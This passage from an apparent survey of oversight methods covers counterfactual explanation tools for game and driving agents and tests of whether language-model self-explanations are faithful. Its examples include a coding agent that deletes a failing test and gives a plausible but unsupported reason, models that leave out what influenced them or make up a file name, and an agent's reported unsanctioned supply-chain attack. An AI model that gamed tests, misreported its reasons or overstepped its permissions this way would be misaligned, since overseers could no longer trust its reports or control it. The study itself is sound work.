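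Even a perfect score would leave the Pong problem unsolved, because a model based on the ball and one based on the paddle will make the same predictions as long as the opponent keeps level with the ball. Good results can also hide a worse error. An earlier version of Madapathi's study reported a 36-fold reduction in safety violations and a precisely learned graph. He has withdrawn both claims, because the graph had no arrows and the task was too easy to reveal this.

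A better test changes the environment so that the competing reasons predict different actions. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives this idea a theoretical basis by presenting a theorem of Richens and Everitt about agents that keep performing well after every local change to how their environment works. In almost all cases, the behaviour of such an agent across those changes determines an approximate causal model of everything that affects its utility, the quantity that measures its success. If the agent always responds optimally, the causal graph is exact. However, the technique requires knowing the agent's utility, and an overseer who suspects misalignment is unsure what that utility is. The theorem also doesn't apply to the Pong agent, because that agent fails when the opponent disappears.

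An overseer with a simulator can still use the same kind of test on a single answer. If the tool's answer is that the car moved left because the gap ahead was closing, the overseer can keep the gap open, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the car still moves left.

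## Answering with a situation in which the agent would have chosen otherwise

To test whether the car still moves left when the gap ahead stays open, an overseer must first guess that the gap matters. A tool can remove the need to guess by searching for a counterfactual state in which the agent would have braked. The changes needed to reach that state show what the choice depended on.

The change to the situation has to be small, or the overseer can't tell which part of it made the difference. It also has to be realistic, because a network's response to an impossible scene is poor evidence of how it will drive. And the agent has to actually choose the foil in the new situation. Such methods are rare, and Saulières counted only five that explain an agent's action with counterfactual states.

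### Trying every small change

When a state consists of a few variables with a few values each, a tool can try changes in order of size, smallest first. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) measures the size of a change as the sum of the differences in the numerical variables, such as coordinates, plus 1 for every categorical variable that differs. The tool runs the policy on the states one unit away from the actual state, then works outwards until the action changes. It returns the nearest states in which this happens. Because the tool runs the policy itself, it is never wrong about what the agent would do.

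The states in which the action stays the same are informative too. In a taxi task, a trained agent picked up its passenger, and only the passenger's destination could change without altering that action. Moving the taxi by one square, or the passenger to another stop, made the agent drive instead, as it should. In another state, a half-trained agent drove away from its passenger, and every one-unit change altered its action.

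Elashkin and Grumberg accept any other action as the alternative. If the overseer names a foil, the search may have to go further, because the agent may choose some third action in states nearer than any in which it chooses the foil. The answer the overseer gets also depends on how somebody decides to measure the size of a change. On the motorway, for example, they must decide whether moving a car by ten metres is a bigger change than slowing it by five metres per second, or than removing it.

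### Drawing a new frame

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, by Olson, Khanna and colleagues, presents a way to generate a new game frame rather than try every small change to the pixels of an existing one. There are too many such changes to try, and most would be meaningless specks. The agent's own network turns a frame s into 256 numbers, z = A(s), and then turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). The researchers train several more networks around it.

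| Network | Job |
|---|---|
| Encoder, E | Compresses the frame into 16 numbers that describe the scene but give away as little as possible about the agent's action |
| Discriminator, D | Tries to guess the action probabilities from those 16 numbers, while E learns to defeat it |
| Generator, G | Draws a frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities |
| Wasserstein autoencoder, E_w and D_w | Converts z into a smoother set of 128 numbers, z_w, and back again |

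Without the discriminator, the generator could redraw the frame from the encoder's output alone, and changing the action probabilities would not change the picture. The Wasserstein autoencoder addresses the problem that, in an ordinary compressed space, many points between the real examples don't correspond to any sensible scene, so a search that passes through them produces nonsense.

To answer a why-not question, the tool starts from the z_w of the actual frame and moves in small steps to minimise

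‖z_w − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z_w), a′))

The first term is the squared distance from the starting point, which keeps the change small. The second falls as the foil, a′, becomes more probable, from −0.69 at a probability of 50 per cent to −2.30 at 90 per cent. The search can therefore add up to 1.61 to the squared distance to raise the foil's probability from 50 to 90 per cent. The tool then converts the final point into action probabilities and passes them to the generator along with the original 16 numbers.

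In Q\*bert, a game about hopping between cubes to change their colour, one generated frame showed that the agent would have gone up and left if it had already visited the cube to the upper right. In Seaquest, a submarine game, an enemy had to appear on the left before the agent would turn round and fire. Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, frames generated by the full method 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version 1.93.

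A realistic frame may still not show a situation in which the agent would choose otherwise. The search adjusts 128 numbers, but the generator receives only the resulting action probabilities, six in Space Invaders. The picture therefore shows what usually goes with those probabilities in a similar scene, which may not be what the search changed. The method also doesn't test whether the agent chooses the foil when shown the finished frame. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) ran that test on five agents, which chose the foil in only 17 to 28 per cent of the new frames.

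How much the frames visibly change also depends on the weight given to defeating the discriminator during training. A low weight makes the changes almost invisible, and a high one distorts the frames. Olson and colleagues used a weight of 50 for most agents, but 100 for the flawed agent in their user study to make its changes easier to see. An overseer therefore shouldn't compare two agents by how much their frames change.

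### Retrieving a real frame

A much simpler method is to record the agent's games and look up the closest frame in which it chose the foil, so the frame shown is always genuine. Olson and colleagues built this *nearest-neighbour* method as a baseline and measured how close two frames were by comparing the agent's own 256-number summaries of them.

But the closest recorded situation is often very different from the original. Even with 25 million recorded frames, the closest match sometimes had many more or fewer enemies, or came from just after the game had restarted. On the motorway, the closest recorded case of braking might have different traffic in every lane, so the overseer couldn't tell which car mattered. The recorded games also included some random moves, which don't explain the agent's choices, so a tool that retrieves frames should confirm that the agent itself would choose the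 foil there.

### Translating a frame from one action to another

Some image programs turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras, changing the animal and leaving the field alone. Huber and colleagues treat the why-not question in the same way. All the frames in which the agent goes left form one class of image, all those in which it goes right form another, and the tool translates a frame between them. They adapted StarGAN, an existing system in which a single generator handles every pair of classes. Training pushes the generator G to meet three demands:

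- The new frame should look real to a discriminator that learns to tell real frames from generated ones.
- The discriminator also learns to guess which action the agent takes in a frame, and the new frame should make it guess the foil.
- Translating the new frame back should recover the original, so the generator has to minimise ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁, where a is the agent's actual action. This discourages unnecessary changes.

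The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, so it works without access to the agent's network. The data must be clean and balanced, so Huber and colleagues removed random moves and duplicate frames and used the same number of frames for each action. Without these steps, the share of new frames that made the agent choose the foil fell from 59 to 45 per cent for one agent. The table gives this share for all five agents.

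| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, standard reward | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, unable to see its own ship | 17% | 53% |

This is a large improvement, but between 30 and 54 per cent of the answers are still false. This is probably because the generator learns to match the discriminator's guess about what the agent would do, rather than what the agent actually does. The check may also be slightly too strict. These agents use the last four frames to detect movement, but the tool draws only one, so the researchers showed the agent the same frame four times, which removed any sign of movement. A tool can run this check almost instantly and withhold the frames that fail, so an overseer should never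 have to see them.

### Situations that can come about

Two states can look alike and still be far apart in the game, for example if a wall separates them. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024), in *RACCER*, therefore look for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one in which the agent chooses the foil. They score each sequence by a weighted sum, L = αR + βF + γS, in which lower is better:

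- R, *reachability*, is the number of actions, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- F, *fidelity*, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself.
- S, *stochastic certainty*, is 1 minus the share of simulated runs in which the agent ends up choosing the foil.

The tool builds a tree of possible futures over 300 rounds. It mostly extends promising branches but sometimes tries neglected ones, and it replays each sequence ten times to allow for chance. At the end it discards every state in which the agent doesn't choose the foil.

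Fidelity is meant to prevent answers that depend on something the agent would never do, but it can also make the answer less relevant to the question. Here are two invented routes to a state in which the motorway agent brakes, with a limit of 20 actions and equal weights.

| Route | R | F | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane, drive on for two seconds and come up behind a slow van | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
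| Hold speed for one second while a car draws level on the left | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.05 |

The tool would choose the van, because the agent was going to change lanes anyway. That answer correctly predicts when the agent will next brake, but the car on the left better explains why the agent didn't brake here.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared their method, RACCER, with GANterfactual-RL in two small grid games, one about shooting a dragon and one about crossing a frozen lake. Every state that RACCER returned obeyed the rules and led the agent to choose the foil. The agent chose the foil in only 58 per cent of GANterfactual-RL's states in the dragon game and 46 per cent on the lake, and about a quarter of its states in the dragon game broke the rules. However, RACCER found no answer to 25 per cent of the questions in the dragon game and 19 per cent on the lake. In most of these cases, the foil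 was an action that a well-trained agent would never take there. RACCER missed an existing answer in 43 of 500 cases in the dragon game and 5 of 400 on the lake.

The most important answer for an overseer may be "this agent would never brake here", but an empty result could mean either that or a failed search. Results were also worse for badly trained agents, which are among those an overseer most needs to understand. On the frozen lake, cutting training to a tenth lowered the share of questions that RACCER answered from 81 to 44 per cent, and the share of GANterfactual-RL's states that triggered the foil from 46 to 20 per cent.

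*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests GANterfactual-RL and RACCER on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations. GANterfactual-RL needed at least 14 hours of training and then answered in under a millisecond, but 18 per cent of its answers broke basic limits, such as the number of bicycles a station can hold. Three versions of RACCER needed no training and never broke the limits, but took 35 to 191 seconds per answer. One of these versions goes back a few steps and searches for past actions that would have led to a different decision now. Singh and colleagues also work backwards, using a model that reconstructs the earlier state from an action and its result.

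None of the bicycle answers was really minimal. The reported scores imply that an average answer changed about 12 of the state's 38 variables with the slowest version of RACCER, 22 or 23 with the two faster versions, and 26 with GANterfactual-RL. An overseer who sees 12 changes at once doesn't know which one mattered.

### Marking what separates the actions

A tool can also leave the scene as it is and mark the parts that led to the choice. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, present VisionMask, a network that produces one mask for each possible action. A mask gives every pixel a value between 0 and 1, and the tool paints over the pixels with low values using the game's background. Training rewards four things:

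1. When the agent sees only what the chosen action's mask keeps, it should still choose that action.
2. When it sees only what another action's mask keeps, it should not choose that action's rival, the one it actually took.
3. When it sees only what a mask removes, it should have no preference.
4. The masks should be small.

The researchers tested VisionMask in six environments against five other ways of highlighting an image. "Same action" in the table is the share of frames in which the agent still chose the same action after masking. "Insertion" measures how quickly the chosen action becomes probable as the tool adds pixels back, starting with those it ranks as most important. Higher is better for both.

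| Environment | Same action: VisionMask | Best rival | Insertion: VisionMask | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 95.9% | 92.2% | 67.6 | 49.0 |
| Enduro (car racing) | 98.7% | 90.3% | 41.2 | 39.1 |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 34.3 | 30.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% | 62.8 | 59.2 |
| VizDoom (3D shooting) | 87.8% | 84.2% | 18.1 | 17.6 |
| Motorway simulator | 98.1% | 97.6% | 25.8 | 25.6 |

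VisionMask came first throughout on these two measures, but its lead on the motorway was tiny. When the researchers showed 63 people some of its masks, over 89 per cent said the masks helped them understand the agent, but the researchers did not test whether the masks actually improved their understanding.

The masks are contrastive in a limited sense. Training requires the mask for "slower" to steer the agent away from changing lane, but not towards slowing down. The mask may therefore mark something that would make the agent speed up, so it isn't a reliable answer to "why didn't it brake?".

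### Pictures that mislead

Generated frames can be impossible. One of Olson and colleagues' Seaquest frames contained two submarines, although no frame in the training data did. Saulières shows a frame from the same method in which the agent supposedly moves Ms. Pac-Man left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing. Small objects such as bullets also tend to vanish, because they cover so few pixels that leaving them out barely increases the generator's training error. Olson and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not eliminate it, by ignoring tiny errors in the background during training. A distant motorcycle might disappear from a generated motorway scene in the same way.

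A frame can also make the agent choose the foil for no reason a person would recognise. Changes too faint to see can flip a neural network's decision, and a search for the smallest change tends to find them. Olson and colleagues warn that a high probability for the foil is therefore a misleading measure of quality on its own.

Insisting on realism brings a different risk. A generator learns what is realistic from the agent's own games, so in Pong it would move the ball and the opponent's paddle together, and the overseer still couldn't tell which of the two the agent was responding to.

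Even when a picture is accurate, people have to come up with the explanation themselves. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They found 46 claims about agents that were based on such maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

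Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents are known for opening a tunnel and sending the ball behind the wall. The map highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. But when they moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the highlighting changed with the tunnel's position, weakening with shifts in one direction and strengthening with shifts in the other. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the map highlighted the displayed score. Tampering with the score lowered the agent's reward by varying amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same. The displayed score did affect how the agent played, but the map couldn't show how.

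This criticism applies to VisionMask, whose masks are saliency maps, and to people's interpretations of counterfactual frames. Huber and colleagues describe a Pac-Man agent that takes a detour to a pill when a ghost is present but goes straight there when the ghost is removed, and conclude that the agent is afraid of the ghost. The frame shows that the choice depended on the ghost. If fear is the reason, the agent should also turn back when the ghost is on the longer route, which would have to be tested.

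### Changing one thing and watching the agent

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it, by naming the feature, what the agent has supposedly learned about it and the behaviour that should result. The experimenter then changes that feature in the game itself rather than in the pixels, so that the new scene still follows the game's rules. Atrey and colleagues mostly measured how the saliency map changed, but an overseer should watch what the agent does, since it could still aim at a tunnel that the map no longer highlights.

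The change must also leave everything else that matters the same. For example, removing a car from the motorway may move the remaining cars up a row in the table the agent receives, and the agent might be reacting to that, so it is safer to move the car further back.

This test can reveal the fault in the motorway agent that cuts in, even though its reward takes no account of the driver behind. The overseer places a car in the left lane 40, 20, 10 and then 5 metres back, keeps its speed and all other traffic the same, and repeats the test in several scenes. If the agent cuts in every time, it is ignoring the car behind. If it waits at 5 metres but cuts in at 10, forcing the other driver to brake hard, it responds to the car, but probably only to avoid a collision, as one would expect from a reward that penalises crashes but nothing less serious.

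## Putting why-not questions to language-model agents

Many current agents run on a language model, which reads a transcript of its instructions and its actions so far, then writes the next action. An overseer can question such an agent in plain language. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass a failing test, and it deletes the test instead of fixing the program. The overseer asks why, and the agent replies that the test was out of date.

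This answer required no simulator or breakdown of the reward, but it is only more generated text. The model produced the deletion from the transcript up to that point, and the answer from a longer transcript that included the deletion and the question. Nothing guarantees that the answer reports what drove the deletion, and it may simply be what a programmer would plausibly say. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Their training also does little to encourage such access. Standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

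Researchers therefore check explanations against behaviour, mainly with two tests. In one, they prompt the model for the smallest change to its input that would have changed its decision, then make that change to see whether the decision changes. In the other, called *counterfactual simulatability*, a reader predicts the model's choices on altered inputs, with and without seeing the model's explanation.

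### Asking what would have changed the decision

A language model generates the counterfactual state itself, whereas the game-playing agents needed a separate tool to find it. In Mayne and colleagues' example, a model classifies a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made the risk low. Suppose the model's classification actually changes at 125, with everything else the same (an invented threshold).

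| The model's answer | Result when someone tries it | What the clinician learns |
|---|---|---|
| "If it had been 110" | Low risk | Blood pressure matters, but the threshold could be anywhere from 110 to just under 135 |
| "If it had been 125" | Low risk | The true threshold, if they also know that 126 would not be enough |
| "If it had been 130" | Still high risk | Something false |

An answer is *valid* if the change flips the decision, and *minimal* if no smaller change would. The answer "110" is valid but not minimal, because it goes 15 points further than needed. Researchers test the change in a new conversation, because the model's earlier verdict could influence the new one.

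Mayne and colleagues gave seven models three yes-or-no tasks, about a person's income, a house's price and a patient's heart disease. Each task had only two to four features and fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every case and find the smallest change exactly.

When researchers asked for any change that would flip the decision, the models usually gave valid answers, but the changes were far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a valid answer every time, but it overshot by an average of 16 per cent of the full range of cases on income, 42 per cent on house prices and 50 per cent on heart disease. In 46 per cent of its answers on how to push a house's price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the task allowed. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of answers gave the smallest change that would flip the decision.

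When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models tended to change too little. On the income task, the average share of valid answers fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The share of minimal answers rose to 14.9 per cent overall, but no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task.

An overseer learns very little from an answer that describes a much larger change than was needed, but an answer can do harm if the change it describes would not have altered the agent's behavior. Suppose the coding agent claims that it would have kept the test if someone had marked it as required, but it would have deleted the test anyway. The overseer may add the label and stop worrying.

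Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. They reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91 per cent of its failed answers failed under every wording, so unstable decisions were not to blame, at least for that model. Arithmetic was not the problem for the strongest models either, since o3 could always pick the closest of four cases. The researchers found a better clue in 30 examples of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning, which often treated the decision as some other model's and never addressed whether DeepSeek's own decision would change. Telling the model to predict its own behaviour raised its validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 per cent.

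Larger models seem to do better when the input is ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then made minimal edits meant to flip their own judgements. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. On film reviews, that share was 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model and 89 per cent for the largest.

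Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their test was harder than flipping a film review, which can be done by replacing every negative word. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would flip a given review. In one of Kalyvas and colleagues' examples, a model rewrote a review that called a film "dull, predictable, and failed to engage" so that it called the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit worked, but it doesn't show which of the three complaints mattered.

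Kalyvas and colleagues also tried a prompt that made the model first list the words behind its decision and then change only those. In most of the 20 combinations of model and task, this guided prompt produced the smallest edits and the ones that best matched the words human annotators had marked as evidence. It also produced more edits that worked than the plain prompt did in 11 of the combinations, mostly with smaller models. But for the three largest Qwen models, it produced the fewest edits that worked. With the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, switching from the plain prompt to the guided one raised the match with human evidence from 43 to 60 per cent but lowered the share of edits that worked from 92 to 82 per cent. Anyone who chose a prompt for these large models by how sensible the edits looked would therefore have chosen the least faithful one.

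### Predicting the model with and without its explanation

An explanation passes the test of counterfactual simulatability if it helps a reader predict what the model will do, even if the model's rule is a bad one. The model doesn't have to find an exact threshold. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". An auditor given an accurate statement of this rule could tell when the model will refuse too much or too little.

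*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would soon leave a company, mainly because they had joined recently. The study's five readers then had to predict GPT-5.2's verdict on a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. GPT-5.2's explanation suggested that the verdict would change, and it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given the same verdict on the first employee, but cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. All five readers predicted GPT-5.2's second verdict correctly when they saw its own explanation, and wrongly when they saw Claude's.

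To score many such cases, the researchers measure the share of the reader's errors that the explanation removes:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a reader is right about 70 cases in 100 without explanations and 80 with them, the explanations have removed 10 of 30 errors, a gain of 33 per cent.

The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, business and ethics. In the six datasets that were tables of records, the altered case was another record that differed in at most two features. The explanations removed between 11.0 and 36.5 per cent of errors, depending on the model. The table shows six of the models, with the share of each model's explanations that misled all five readers.

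| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with | Errors removed | Misled every reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

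The readers were also AI models, and without explanations they predicted too often that the model would change its verdict. Part of the gain came from reducing this error. One reader wrongly predicted a change in 39 per cent of the cases where the verdict stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20 per cent.

Readers also learned nearly as much from explanations written by other models. In the 2026 study, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same verdict. For the GPT-5 models, the share of errors removed fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. They may be right, but a competent outsider's account of why such a case would get such a verdict provided about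 nine-tenths of the benefit.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. Explanations removed 43 per cent of errors about diabetes but only 6 per cent about moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made readers considerably less accurate. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Its answer to "why didn't you swerve?" was therefore a respectable principle that it did not follow, and its choice had depended on the victims' sex.

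This kind of concealment was not typical. On the income task, explanations were more likely to mislead when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models mostly struggled to describe how they weighed the relevant facts.

### When the readers are people

Human readers have gained much less. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question and predicted its answer to a related one, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 5 per cent fewer errors. This gain of 14 correct answers out of 700 could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21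 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Some of GPT-4's explanations helped people predict its answer to a related question, because they stated a criterion that it also applied there. Others gave a persuasive detail that had no bearing on that answer, and this mix is bad for an overseer. In one explanation of the second kind, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly concluded that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to show how an explanation can lead people away from a correct prediction.

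AI readers in the same study improved by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the reader. On the questions that people also answered, the AI reader's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for coin-flipping. Results from AI readers, including the 11.0 to 36.5 per cent above, are therefore weak evidence of how much a human overseer would gain.

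The kind of explanation matters too, and a why-not question asked after the fact may produce one of the less helpful kinds. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, while an AI reader predicted their answers to other questions about the same passage. Justifications written after the answer improved the reader's accuracy by 3 to 4 percentage points, while step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved it by 18 to 24 points. A tool also altered the passage to find the sentence that most affected the answer, and naming that sentence gave a gain of 10 to 17 points. When another model rewrote such findings in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

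In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues found that readers predicted Qwen models' behavior better from the models' short explanations than from the reasoning the models wrote beforehand, which was about five times as long.

### How an explanation can be informative and wrong

The 2025 and 2026 studies led by Mayne set different standards, which is why they appear to disagree about whether self-explanations are reliable. The 2025 study, which calls them unreliable, requires a model to locate the point at which its decision changes, while the 2026 study, which makes a positive case for them, only requires the explanation to indicate roughly which way a feature pushes the decision. The explanation "his blood pressure is high" helps a reader predict a model's verdicts on patients at 100 and 180, even if the model can't identify its threshold of 125.

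An explanation can even name the wrong feature and still score well. As an invented example, suppose a model judges heart risk by age alone but always cites cholesterol. Older patients tend to have higher cholesterol, so in 80 of 100 altered cases both features lead to the same verdict. A reader who believes the explanation predicts those 80 correctly and gets the other 20 wrong. If the reader would have got 70 right without it, the explanation has removed a third of their errors. The best models in the 2026 study achieved about the same reduction, yet in this example cholesterol played no part in any decision. The problem is the same as with the Pong agent that watched its opponent's paddle.

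An overseer who wants a general sense of what a model will do may find its explanations useful. But to learn whether a particular improper reason decided a particular case, the overseer has to change that reason and keep everything else the same.

### Testing the stated reason

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of experiment with a system called CHIVE. The system looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses. Another model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. An investigation costs about one or two dollars.

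In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain a function called randomNum(max, min). With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, even though it usually worked through the arithmetic correctly first. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names had caused the mistake, but nothing in the model's written working showed this.

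Karvonen and colleagues also asked models directly about a known influence. Users described a personal dispute and added their own view of who was in the wrong. When this view had changed the model's verdict, the researchers asked the model to explain its answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the user's view 1 per cent of the time, and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B never did. When the influence was a hint planted in an exam question, the two models mentioned it 9 and 38 per cent of the time, respectively.

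Training can improve a model's predictions about itself. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing the user's view would change its verdict. After training on about 37,000 results from CHIVE, it predicted a change in 82 per cent of the cases where the view had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. But in a related experiment, a different model trained on the same kind of results predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. This suggests that Qwen had learned from the results rather than through introspection, and it counts against the small self-knowledge advantage in the 2026 study. Training models to write full explanations was less successful. The explanations helped weak AI readers but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

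### Explaining one step of a long run

Most of this evidence comes from single decisions, but a coding agent may take hundreds of steps. It may delete a test at step 200 because of a sentence it read at step 12. To test this, someone would have to restore the files and transcript to step 12, remove the sentence and let the agent continue, repeating the process many times because the agent's output varies. The agent might then take a different route and never reach the decision about the test. Removing the sentence just before step 200 takes less computation, but what the agent wrote after reading it may still reflect it. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that developers rarely build counterfactual checks into agents' workflows.

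About 9 per cent of the prompts in CHIVE's main source came from agents' transcripts. In one of the published cases, a model made up a file name for a tool instead of reporting that the file was missing, because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported the problem. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents in simulations of social life carried out the decisions they stated, but those decisions did not follow from their own reasoning. An overseer who read the reasoning could therefore expect the wrong action.

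*Project Ariadne* (2026) altered agents' written reasoning. In one case, it forced an agent to accept a premise denying that humans are changing the climate, and the agent's final answer stayed almost the same. The paper concludes that the written reasoning was a justification after the fact, but an agent that noticed the false premise and recovered from it would also produce this result. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces an agent's action to earlier events and sentences in the run, without asking the agent to explain it.

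None of these studies measures whether an agent's explanation of one step helps people predict what it does later in a long run. But investigators already have to explain what agents did in such runs. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined why the model Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, an attack through software that others rely on.

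The models in the prediction studies also had no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open how explanations would fare if a model were trying to hide its reasoning, the case that most concerns an overseer who suspects misalignment.

The overseer can still test the coding agent's stated reason without relying on its honesty. They restore the run to just before the deletion and let the agent continue 30 times with an added note that the test is current and 30 times without it. If the agent deletes the test about equally often either way, its stated reason did not determine whether it deleted the test.

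## Testing whether people learn what an agent is pursuing

Even a true answer helps an overseer only if they draw the right conclusion from it. Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident about predicting GPT-4 after reading its explanations, but hardly any better at it. Studies of game-playing and driving agents can also test whether people work out what each agent earned rewards for, because the researchers trained the agents themselves and know what the rewards were.

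Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish subjective from objective measures of an explanation. Subjective measures are participants' own ratings of, for example, their confidence or satisfaction, while objective measures score what participants do, such as predicting the agent's next action. They criticize researchers for often calling an explanation successful because people rated it highly. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey by Milani and colleagues in which only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning included a user study.

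Gyevnar and Towers describe several objective measures for people who want to find faults in an agent. The motorway questions in the table are invented examples.

| What the participant identifies | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The next action | Will the car brake or change lane? | It may be easy to guess, and it says little about long-term aims |
| The next sub-goal | What is the car trying to do over the next ten seconds? | Researchers have no agreed way to establish the right answer |
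| The overall goal | Is the car driving for speed or for the right-hand lane? | Researchers must train a separate agent for each goal |
| A change that would alter the action | Would the car have braked if the left lane had been full? | A counterfactual state gives the answer away |

They also recommend including a group that sees no explanation, because people may do well just by knowing the game.

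### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. All four groups watched clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, and three could ask why it had taken an action or why it had not taken another. Of those three, one got short causal answers, one got more detailed causal answers, and one was told only which variable an action was likely to increase. The fourth group got no explanations. Everyone then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

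| Explanation | Average score (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Short causal answers | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal answers | 10.20 |
| Variable the action affects | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Only the short causal answers led to significantly better scores than no explanation (p = 0.006). The group without explanations scored barely above 8, the score someone would get by always answering "I don't know". But the averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for that answer, so people rarely chose it. Scored this way, people were right about 53 per cent of the time without an explanation and 68 per cent with the short causal answers. Guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time if "I don't know" was one of the three options, or 33 per cent if it was a fourth.

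This gain doesn't show that participants learned the agent's reasons. The causal answers describe the game rather than the policy, so they help people predict an agent only if it plays sensibly. The study also mixed why and why-not questions, so it can't show which kind helped. People who asked more questions didn't score higher.

People can also learn something true about an agent without getting better at predicting it. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) ran a laboratory study in which 124 students with no AI training watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its target, then saw its choice along with reward bars for every action, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers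 scored these descriptions.

Only people who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

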